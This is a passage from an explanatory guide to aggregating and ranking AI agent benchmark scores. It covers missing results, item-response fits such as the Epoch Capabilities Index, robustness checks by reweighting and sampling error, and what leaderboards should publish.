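V did better on the only test that both agents ran, but its average is 15 points lower because its other test was harder. A developer could inflate an agent's average by running it only on easy tests.

Scoring a missing result as zero removes that incentive, but it treats a test nobody ran as a complete failure. It gives U 50 and V 40, which still ranks U above V, and that order is wrong if the web-browsing result is representative.

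A real zero is different from a missing score. In AgentBench's 2023 results, claude-2 scored 0.0 in Web Browsing, and its overall score of 2.49 includes that zero. Treating the zero as missing would raise the overall score to 2.85, the average of the other seven ratios, and increase claude-2's lead over claude from 0.05 to 0.41, even though the model had not improved.

The opposite mistake is to record a technical fault as a zero. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently, which makes an agent look worse than it is. A score table should therefore list failed attempts, tasks never run, and invalid runs separately.

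### Shared tests and filled gaps

A safer method is to compare agents only on tests they have all run. V then scores 80 and U scores 60, and the difficulty of the other tests doesn't matter. But this method discards half the results in the table, and the loss grows with the number of agents. Keeping only the models that ran every benchmark in HAL's data would remove 45 of the 54 models.

Comparing each pair of agents on the tasks both have run would keep more of the data. But because different pairs share different tasks, the results might form a cycle, as they can in a majority vote.

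Another option is imputation, filling each gap with an estimate, commonly the average score of the agents that ran the test. V then gets U's 90 for email and U gets V's 40 for coding, so V averages 70.0 and U averages 63.3. The order is now right, but the method assumes that the weaker agent would have coded as well as the stronger one. With more agents, each missing score is replaced by an average one, so gaps help weak agents and hurt strong ones.

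### Voting with incomplete ballots

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) adapts the Borda count to tables with missing scores. For each test, the method ranks the systems that ran, then considers every complete ranking that keeps them in that order, giving each equal weight. If two systems ran and a third did not, the third could have come first, second or last, so it beats the higher-ranked system in one of the three rankings and the lower-ranked system in two.

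In general, if a system did not run a test, its chance of beating the system ranked r out of n on that test is r / (n + 1). It always receives half the Borda points available on that test. In the example of the two invented agents, each gets half a point on the email test and half a point on the coding test. V also gets one point for winning the web-browsing test, so it leads by two points to one.

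If claude-2's zero in AgentBench were a missing score, the rule would move claude-2 from third place to second among the eight commercial models. Its Borda points would rise from 34 to 37.5, while gpt-3.5-turbo's would fall from 35.5 to 35.

Himmi and colleagues tested their method by deleting scores at random from four collections of language-task results. They compared each method's rankings before and after the deletions using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. With roughly 5 to 40 per cent of scores missing, their method's tau was more than 0.1 higher than the tau from averaging the remaining scores.

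Scores deleted at random are easier to handle than the gaps on a real leaderboard, though, where expensive agents are left out of expensive tests and developers may not publish poor results. Giving an agent half the points for a test it did not run is too generous to a weak agent and too harsh on a strong one. Ranking agents within each test removes the effect of the test's difficulty, but an agent can still place well because only weak rivals ran that test.

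### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A fitted model can use the rest of the table to estimate how an agent would have done on a test it missed. Item response theory, which came out of educational testing, does this for students who sat different exams. It gives each agent an ability C and each test a difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

An agent whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope, α, controls how quickly the expected score rises with ability. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best explain all the observed scores, and ignores missing scores.

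With a slope of 1 for every test, the equation implies that the odds of success of the two invented agents, U and V, differ by the same factor on every test. On web browsing, U's odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and V's are 80 to 20, or 4, which is 2.67 times as high.

U's odds on email are 9, so V's should be 24, a success rate of 96 per cent. V's odds on coding are 0.67, so U's should be 0.25, or 20 per cent. With these estimates filled in, V averages 72.0 and U averages 56.7.

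The comparison depends entirely on the shared web-browsing test. If V had scored 50 there through bad luck, the model would have rated it below U. If V had not run that test at all, we could not tell from its results whether it was better than U or had just taken a different test.

Two agents can also be compared through a third that shares some tests with each of them, although errors build up along the chain. Hardy and colleagues warn that a statistical model with built-in assumptions can produce estimates even for groups of results that have no link between them. Anyone publishing a fitted ranking should therefore first check that the agents are linked, because the estimates may look plausible even if they aren't.

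### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this approach to rank language models. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses an S-shaped curve because benchmark scores tend to rise roughly along such a curve over time and with more computing power.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes:

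| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range. Scores close to 0 or 100 per cent on any benchmark are little help in measuring a model's ability. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores are between 10 and 90 per cent. It leaves out Elo ratings because the equation needs scores with a minimum and a maximum.

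The index uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model's ability. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range as the score, with a 90 per cent interval. In one of its tables, GPT-5.2 scores 153.3, with an interval from 151.7 to 155.1. Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, but its interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8, so its place in the ranking is much less certain.

The equation does not determine the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. The scale has no maximum, and a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores.

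### Why old scores move

A model's ECI score can change even if nobody has run the model again. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, this is because all the data are fitted together. A new model's results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which changes what older scores on that benchmark imply about ability.

A change in the anchors' estimated abilities can change every other model's score. Suppose new results increase the estimated gap between the two anchors by 5 per cent. Their scores stay at 130 and 150 by definition, so every other gap on the scale shrinks. A model at 170 would drop to about 168.1 even if its own estimated ability stayed the same.

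Scores in two of Epoch AI's tables differ by this much. The table that appears to be older lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 and GPT-5.4 at 156.1. The table that includes GPT-5.2's score above reverses their order, with Gemini at 154.6 and GPT-5.4 at 156.5. The apparently older table also gives an interval for GPT-5, which is impossible under the current method because GPT-5 is an anchor and so has no uncertainty. The method evidently changed between the two tables, and new data may also have contributed to the differences.

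Refitting uses the latest evidence, which AgentBench's frozen weights do not, but it also changes old scores. The ECI is a good choice for studying long-term progress as long as all the scores come from the same fit.

The fit also doesn't account for why a score is missing. If a developer publishes scores only for the tests on which its model did unusually well, the model's estimated ability will be too high. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether good or bad.

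### What explains success on HAL

An agent's results depend on its scaffold as well as its model, so a single ability score for each model omits the scaffold's effect. Hardy and colleagues fitted a larger statistical model to 29,923 HAL runs on 1,117 tasks. It has terms for the difficulty of each benchmark and task, for the general strength of each model and scaffold, and for combinations of these, such as a model that does unusually well with a particular scaffold.

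The fit estimates how much each of these varies. The table gives the standard deviations in log-odds. The last column, calculated from them, shows what a 50 per cent chance of success becomes with an advantage of one standard deviation.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark difficulty | 2.45 | 92% |
| Task difficulty within a benchmark | 2.41 | 92% |
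| Scaffold suits the task | 1.03 | 74% |
| Model suits the task | 0.88 | 71% |
| General strength of the scaffold | 0.79 | 69% |
| General strength of the model | 0.78 | 69% |
| Scaffold suits the benchmark | 0.69 | 67% |
| Model and scaffold together suit the benchmark | 0.55 | 63% |
| Model suits the benchmark | 0.52 | 63% |
| Model suits the scaffold | 0.36 | 59% |

The first two rows show that averaging over whichever tasks an agent ran is unreliable, because the choice of benchmark can affect success far more than the choice of model. The scaffold estimates are rough because there were only 13 scaffolds, and the 95 per cent interval for their general strength runs from 0.06 to 1.74.

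HAL ranks the underlying models less reliably than it ranks complete systems, as the first section showed, partly because the order of the models can change with the scaffold. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree between two scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. Their list of scaffolds for the customer-service benchmark includes a "few-shot" one, apparently the one that Kapoor and colleagues had rejected for leaked data. If its results were still faulty, they could distort the figures for that benchmark.

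### Nine benchmarks for the price of one

Someone ranking models on varied agent tasks can use either many tasks from one benchmark or a few from each of several. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine HAL benchmarks, instead of one, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

The table above nearly reproduces this result. With one scaffold and so many tasks that task noise disappears, reliability on b benchmarks is

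M / (M + S + B/b)

M is the variance in the models' general strength (0.78² = 0.61), and S is the variance from how well each model suits the scaffold (0.36² = 0.13). B is the variance from how well each model suits the benchmark, either on its own or in combination with the scaffold (0.52² + 0.55² = 0.57). The formula gives 0.46 for one benchmark and 0.76 for nine. Adding benchmarks averages out the advantages specific to each, but reducing the effect of S requires testing more scaffolds.

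The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of 0.71. The projection assumes that benchmarks are about equally informative and cost nothing extra to set up, but Kapoor and colleagues report that setting one up could take someone a week before HAL's shared software existed. For a leaderboard that already has several benchmarks, though, running every new agent on a small common set of tasks seems worth the cost. It would also create the overlap that a fitted ranking needs.

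### Fitted rankings against plain averages

Hardy and colleagues then checked whether the strength they fitted for each model predicted its results on other benchmarks better than its plain average on HAL did. Two of the outside benchmarks overlapped with HAL, so they removed the matching HAL results for those comparisons. The table shows Kendall's tau between each ranking and the outside benchmark's ranking.

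| Outside benchmark | Models compared | Plain average | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (calling tools) | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (typed commands) | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The fitted strengths did better than the plain average in all four comparisons, with an average tau of 0.79 against 0.46. But the samples are small, and the 95 per cent intervals for all four differences include zero. On BFCL, seven models form only 21 pairs, of which the fitted ranking put 18 in the right order and the plain average 15.

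Leaving out any one model did not reverse the result, so a single lucky case is unlikely to explain it. This is encouraging evidence for fitted rankings, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from handling missing scores and how much from separating models from scaffolds.

### What a single ability hides

A model with one ability per agent assumes that agents differ only in overall strength. It predicted that V would score 96 per cent on email because V was good at web browsing. If V's developer had trained it mainly for browsing and coding, V might score only 30 per cent on email. V's average over the three tests would then be 50, below U's predicted 56.7, and the fitted ranking would be wrong.

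Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. It publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general score of 160, but less well elsewhere.

According to *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, most people solve abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI almost perfectly but score close to chance on tests like GPQA, which asks difficult science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't put people above these models on one test and below them on the other, so the analysis fits four skills instead of one.

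HAL's results suggest that a single ability explains much of current agents' performance, but far from all of it. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the variance from how well particular models, or models paired with a scaffold, suit particular benchmarks (0.57) is almost as large as the variance in models' general strength (0.61).

Estimating several abilities for each agent can represent these differences, but it requires more results per agent. For most of its field-specific indexes, Epoch AI requires scores between 5 and 95 per cent on at least two benchmarks in the field, and some models with a general score don't have enough such scores. The agents with the most missing results are therefore the hardest to describe with more than a single number.

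## Testing whether the ranking survives other reasonable choices

The choices of scale, weights, aggregation rule and treatment of missing scores usually have defensible alternatives. A robustness check shows which parts of the ranking depend on those choices. Builders of country indices have long run such checks. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) lists what to vary: the set of indicators, the data within their margins of error, the handling of missing values, the scales, the weights and the aggregation rule.

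For an agent leaderboard, the procedure can be short:

1. List the scales, weights and rules that a reasonable critic could defend, before looking at who wins under each.
2. Recompute the whole ranking under every one of them.
3. Record, for each pair of agents, whether their order ever changes.
4. Add sampling error, since another set of tasks would have given other scores.
5. Report agents as tied if their order changes or if the gap between them is within the error.

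The list should leave out rules that don't suit the data. The geometric mean doesn't suit AgentBench's 2023 results, because a single score of zero would move claude-2 from second place to last.

### Five rankings from one table

Five of the schemes from earlier sections are defensible for AgentBench's eight commercial models. These are the places they produce, calculated from the scores in *AgentBench*:

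| Model | Published rule | Same rule, commercial pool only | Plain average | Equal weight per task | Mean win rate among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| claude-2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| claude | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| claude-instant | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| chat-bison-001 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
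| text-davinci-002 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Kendall's tau with the published order | – | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

The eight models form 28 pairs, and 23 of those pairs keep their order under all five schemes. The other five are the three pairs among claude-2, claude and gpt-3.5-turbo, and the two that pair claude-instant with the models listed below it.

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. If two of the 28 pairs are reversed, tau is (26 − 2) / 28 = 0.86.

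With few agents, tau changes in large steps. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026), a study of ratings for positioning and navigation systems, notes that one swapped pair among seven items changes tau by about 0.095, and that tau understates instability concentrated in a few middle ranks. It therefore uses tau alongside the range of ranks each system occupies.

Tau also rises when the table includes agents that score far below the leaders. Among the eight commercial models in AgentBench, reversing the three pairs formed by claude-2, claude and gpt-3.5-turbo gives a tau of 0.79. If those were the only reversals in the full table of 27 models, tau would be 0.98, even though the order from second to fourth place would be just as doubtful.

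Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how misleading a high rank correlation can be, using five question-answering benchmarks. After adjusting for ability, they kept the half of the questions that least favoured particular model families, and weighted those questions to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty. The new rankings had a tau of 0.90 to 0.95 with the old ones. But 31 to 47 per cent of pairs changed order among models from different families that had originally scored within one percentage point of each other.

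Part of that comes from using a shorter test. Random halves of the same size reversed 11 to 25 per cent of the close pairs on four of the benchmarks, and as many as the chosen half did on the fifth. A high tau is good evidence that strong models rank above weak ones, but it provides little evidence about the order of neighbouring models.

### Leaving out one environment at a time

Dropping each environment in turn shows whether any one of them decides the order. For AgentBench, this means averaging seven normalised scores instead of eight. The figures are again calculated from the published results:

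| Environment left out | What changes among the eight models | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Operating System | claude passes claude-2 | 0.93 |
| Database | claude passes claude-2 | 0.93 |
| Knowledge Graph | claude-instant passes text-davinci-003 | 0.93 |
| Digital Card Game | claude and gpt-3.5-turbo pass claude-2 | 0.86 |
| Lateral Thinking Puzzles | The last three models reverse their order | 0.79 |
| House-Holding | gpt-3.5-turbo passes claude-2 and claude | 0.86 |
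| Web Shopping | Nothing | 1.00 |
| Web Browsing | claude-instant passes text-davinci-003 | 0.93 |

Web Shopping is the only task that can be removed without changing the order, which is consistent with its small effective weight. Whichever task is removed, gpt-4 stays first. The next three places always go to claude-2, claude and gpt-3.5-turbo, and the last four go to the other models.

*DashArena* (2026), a benchmark of models that build interactive data dashboards, ran the same test by leaving out topics. No omission reversed the order of more than two of the 28 pairs of models, or moved any of the eight models more than two places. The ranking did not change when it was based on average win rates instead of the statistical model behind the ratings.

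Leaving out one component is a mild test when there are many. Removing one of eight equally weighted environments only raises the weight of each of the others from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent, and two people building the same score could easily choose weights that differ by more than that.

### How much weight has to move

A more direct approach asks how far the weights must change before a given lead disappears. Huang calls this distance the sign-flip radius. Let d_x be agent A's lead over agent B in environment x, which is negative where B is ahead. Let π⁰_x be the current weights and π_x a new set, none of them negative and all adding up to 1. Then

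radius = the smallest possible Σ |π_x − π⁰_x| for which Σ π_x d_x ≤ 0

The sum counts moved weight twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so a radius of 0.25 means moving 12.5 percentage points. Huang defined the radius for groups of tasks, such as the software projects in SWE-bench, but it works the same way for environments. The smallest shift that erases A's lead takes weight from the environment where A leads by the most and gives it to the one where B leads by the most. If the first environment has no weight left to give, the rest comes from the environment where A has its next largest lead.

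claude-2 leads claude by 0.044 under AgentBench's rule (0.05 after rounding). Its largest normalised lead is in the card game, (55.5 − 40.9) / 12.0 = 1.22, and its largest deficit is in Web Browsing, 25.0 / 11.6 = 2.16. Moving one percentage point of weight from the card game to Web Browsing therefore costs claude-2 0.01 × (1.22 + 2.16) = 0.034. After about 1.3 points the two models are level, and any further shift puts claude ahead. The card game's weight would then be 11.2 per cent instead of 12.5, and Web Browsing's 13.8.

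The same calculation for every pair of neighbours gives:

| Higher model | Lower model | Gap in overall score | Weight that must move (percentage points) | Main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | claude-2 | 1.52 | 84.9 | Almost everything to Web Shopping |
| claude-2 | claude | 0.04 | 1.3 | Card game to Web Browsing |
| claude | gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.13 | 2.4 | House-Holding to Operating System |
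| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | 0.61 | 21.8 | Card game and Database to Knowledge Graph |
| text-davinci-003 | claude-instant | 0.11 | 3.3 | Web Browsing to puzzles |
| claude-instant | chat-bison-001 | 0.21 | 6.5 | Puzzles to card game |
| chat-bison-001 | text-davinci-002 | 0.14 | 5.6 | Puzzles to Knowledge Graph |

gpt-4's lead over claude-2 survives almost any weighting. claude-2 is ahead only in Web Shopping, by 0.3 points out of 100, so that environment would need more than 97 per cent of the weight. At the other extreme, nobody could defend equal weights so precisely that a shift of 1.3 points would be out of the question. Changing the reference pool alone moves the relative weights by far more.

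The shift needed to erase a lead depends on the size of the lead divided by the spread of the environment-by-environment differences between the two models. For example, claude's lead over gpt-3.5-turbo is larger than text-davinci-003's over claude-instant, but a smaller shift erases it. This is because claude and gpt-3.5-turbo have very different strengths, which widens the spread.

### Leads that no weighting can reverse

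If one agent scores at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, no set of positive weights can rank it lower. gpt-4 beats claude, claude-instant, chat-bison and text-davinci-002 in all eight environments, so the sign-flip radius for each of these four pairs is infinite. They are the only such pairs among the 28.

A model that outscores another on every task ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, but some of its wins may be due to chance. gpt-4 leads claude 29.0 to 25.0 in Web Browsing, and a different sample of web pages might have reversed that result. gpt-4's overall lead would barely change, but it would no longer be guaranteed under every weighting.

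### Drawing weights at random

The sign-flip radius describes the worst case. To see how common a reversal is, a builder can draw many sets of weights at random and count how often the ranking reverses. The OECD handbook draws a number between 0 and 1 for each indicator, divides each number by the total so that the weights add up to 1, and repeats this 10,000 times. It applies this method to the correlation between an index and an outside measure. The navigation study draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose simplest form makes every set of weights equally likely. The study reports how often the winner differs from the most frequent winner.

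*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) re-ranks countries and uses two further summaries. The rank acceptability index is the share of draws in which a country gets a given rank, and the pairwise winning index is the share in which it ranks above another given country.

For two agents and evenly spread weights, the pairwise index can be calculated exactly, without simulation. On AgentBench's normalised scores, claude-2 is ahead of claude in 62 per cent of all possible weightings and ahead of gpt-3.5-turbo in 61 per cent, while claude is ahead of gpt-3.5-turbo in 58 per cent. For each of these three pairs, the published order is more common than the reverse, but not by much. By contrast, claude-2 overtakes gpt-4 in fewer than one weighting in a trillion.

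These percentages depend on which weightings the builder allows, and they are not probabilities that one model is better. The even spread includes some lopsided weightings. With eight environments, the largest weight in a draw averages 34 per cent and the smallest 1.6 per cent. Most builders would want a narrower range around weights they could defend.

Huang used such a range on AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs graded by experts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept first place under all 1,000 sets of weights drawn around equal weights. But in a tenth of the draws it led by at most 1.65 percentage points, less than the two points Huang requires to call a difference practically important.

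### Adding sampling error

Every calculation so far treats the scores as exact. claude-2 completed 54 per cent of 50 household tasks, so the standard error of its success rate is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) = 0.070, or 7 percentage points. Dividing this by the pool's average of 13.0 and then by the eight environments gives 0.07 in the overall score. The noise from this one environment is therefore larger than the gap of 0.05 between claude-2 and claude.

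The card game and the puzzles don't return success rates, but the formula still gives an upper limit on the noise for any score between 0 and 100. For claude-2, the 20 card games contribute at most 0.12 to the noise in the overall score and the 50 puzzles at most 0.14, compared with 0.01 for the 200 shopping tasks. Most of the noise comes from the small tests, and the puzzles' heavy weight increases their share. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) describes the same effect in an equal-weight average of six benchmarks, which behaved like the smallest of the six.

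gpt-4's lead passes this test too. Even with every environment at its upper limit, and with no allowance for the two models having faced the same tasks, the standard error of its lead over claude-2 is about 0.31. The lead is nearly five times that.

Agents usually attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set tends to move their scores together. This makes a confidence interval for the difference between two agents' scores more useful than one for each score. A common way to compute it is the bootstrap. The builder draws tasks at random from each environment, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, and keeps all agents' results on each task together. The builder then recomputes the difference for thousands of such samples and takes the middle 95 per cent of the differences as the interval. This requires results for each task, which AgentBench's published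 score table doesn't contain.

Standard formulas for standard error can also mislead when a benchmark has only a few hundred items, according to a warning from Bowyer and colleagues cited in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025). In an extreme case, claude-2 scored 0.0 in Web Browsing, and the formula gives that score a standard error of zero, even though the model might have scored differently on another set of web pages.

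### Most of the SWE-bench top ten is too close to call

Huang combined reweighting and sampling error on SWE-bench Verified. For each of the 45 pairs among the ten highest-scoring submissions, Huang compared the published success rates with rates that count all 12 software projects equally, and bootstrapped the difference. Huang called a pair "stable" if the interval excluded zero, the gap was at least two percentage points, and the new weights didn't change the conclusion.

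| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Stable | 5 |
| Conclusion changes with the weights | 1 |
| Too close to call | 39 |

Weighting the projects equally changed the gap by at least one point in 38 pairs and by at least five points in seven. Only one pair counts as sensitive to the weights, because for nearly all the others the noise was too large to establish a winner.

Chance could explain some of the five stable pairs, because 45 separate 95 per cent intervals would produce about two false winners on average even if all ten submissions were equally good. Huang therefore also calculated wider intervals that hold for all 45 pairs at once, and none of those excluded zero. The ordinary interval is fine for comparing two agents chosen in advance, but a reader who picks the most striking pair from the table needs the wider one.

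Ignoring sampling error can also make a ranking look more fragile than it is. Huang simulated two agents, one of which was better on every task. A rule based only on how far the estimated gap between them moved under new weights wrongly flagged the comparison as weight-sensitive in 47 of 300 runs. A rule that accounted for uncertainty correctly identified the stable winner in 299 of the 300.

### Why some rankings barely move

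In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much steadier ranking. They tested 13 models on 800 financial queries that require calling data tools, and averaged nine measures of each run, from the choice of tools to the quality of the final answer. They then dropped each measure in turn, gave groups of measures equal weight, and replaced the mean with the median. No version reversed more than one of the 78 pairs of models, which gives a tau of at least 0.974, and the top three never changed.

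In the score table, first-placed Claude Opus 4.6 equals or beats eight of its 12 rivals on all nine measures, so no set of positive weights could rank any of those eight above it. For example, it ties with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one measure and beats it on the other eight. In the equal-weight and median versions, the only models to change places were those ranked eighth and ninth, whose published scores were 0.589 and 0.585.

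Some weightings would overturn this ranking, but Cao and colleagues had no reason to try them. For example, the weakest model, Qwen-3.5-9B, would come first if only efficiency and avoiding repeated calls counted. It has perfect scores on both, largely because it calls so few tools. The high tau means that the ranking holds under modest changes to a sensible set of weights, which is what most readers need to know.

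In *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the top-ranked agent stayed first when the components of the score were reweighted, but not when a whole component was removed. The paper scored ten research agents on how completely their reports answered "consensus" questions, which most expert reports of the same type address, and "differentiating" questions, which are less common.

| Weight, consensus to differentiating | First place | Tau with the published order |
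|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.96 |
| 1:3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.96 |
| 2:1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.73 |
| Differentiating only | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.87 |
| Consensus only | GLM-5.3 | 0.60 |

GLM-5.3 leads by 0.3 points on consensus questions (67.4 to 67.1) and trails by 3.1 on differentiating questions (51.1 to 54.2). If we treat the overall score as a weighted average of the two, GLM-5.3 leads only when differentiating questions get less than about 9 per cent of the weight. Anyone who thinks those questions matter at all will probably give them more than that.

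Sampling error casts more doubt on Claude's first place than the choice of weights does. Claude leads by 2.0 points overall, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.7 to 4.7. The agents in third to seventh place are within 1.5 points of each other, which would explain why tau falls to 0.73 even though Claude stays first. The three agents at the bottom are five points further back, so their place there is much more certain.

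*StoreBench* (2026), which has models run a simulated online shop, shows that changing the weights usually reorders only models with similar scores. The top four models and the last one keep their ranks under three different weightings of business results, reliability and continuity. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which score 0.552 and 0.538, swap places when reliability counts for more.

A ranking is therefore likely to hold when the gaps between scores are large compared with the noise and the components mostly rank the agents in a similar order. The top of SWE-bench is hard to rank because ten strong submissions have similar results. Rankings on diverse benchmarks tend to be less stable, as Zhang and Hardt found, because the components' rankings differ more.

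The severity of the test also matters. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models that imitate survey respondents, found that cutting the score to two of its five components reshuffled the models considerably. The new order's Spearman correlation with the original, which has the same scale as tau, was only 0.50. Under every weighting, however, simple statistical baselines fitted to the survey data beat all the language models. A builder should check the claims that readers will take away, since these may hold up better than the full order.

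### Choices that reweighting can't test

*CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments, ranks them in the same order under four sets of weights. But varying only the weights does not reveal that second to fourth place depend on whether the average includes sessions in which the behaviour of interest could not be measured.

The ranking can also depend on the choice of judge. When Cao and colleagues replaced the language model that judges FinTrace, two pairs of models changed places instead of one, including the models in second and third. Wang and colleagues also tried a second judge, which scored reports eight points lower on average, but none of the 28 pairs of agents that were more than two points apart under the first judge changed order.

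Test settings can matter more than either. In *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), four of 12 models rank first under at least one configuration of the test software, and the choice of scaffold has a similar effect on agents' rankings. Recomputing the ranking from a finished score table can't reveal these effects, because different settings would have produced different scores.

### What to publish with an overall score

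Most of these checks take minutes for anyone who has the data. The difficulty is usually that the data aren't there. In their audit of benchmark papers, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that none of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models, and none identified the exact software image of its test environment. A leaderboard that reports an overall score should publish:

- **The full score table.** It needs every agent's score in every environment, the number of tasks, and separate marks for zeros, missing runs and invalid runs. Task-by-task results allow others to calculate intervals.
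- **The formula.** This covers the scale, the weights, the aggregation rule and the treatment of gaps, in enough detail for a reader to reproduce one agent's total by hand.
- **The reference pool.** If other agents' results set the scale or the weights, readers need to know which agents, and when the builder last updated the list.
- **The version.** Tasks, grader, scaffold and environment all change. The date of each run belongs here too, because providers can point an existing model name at a new model without notice.
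- **Intervals.** Those for the differences between neighbouring agents are the most useful. The builder should say what was resampled and whether the intervals hold for one pair or for the whole table.
- **The reversals found.** This means listing the alternatives tried and the pairs that changed order under each. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how language models adjust their tone, is a good model. It states that the top four models and the bottom two are the same under every composite rule tried, and that the order within the top three is an artefact of the weights.
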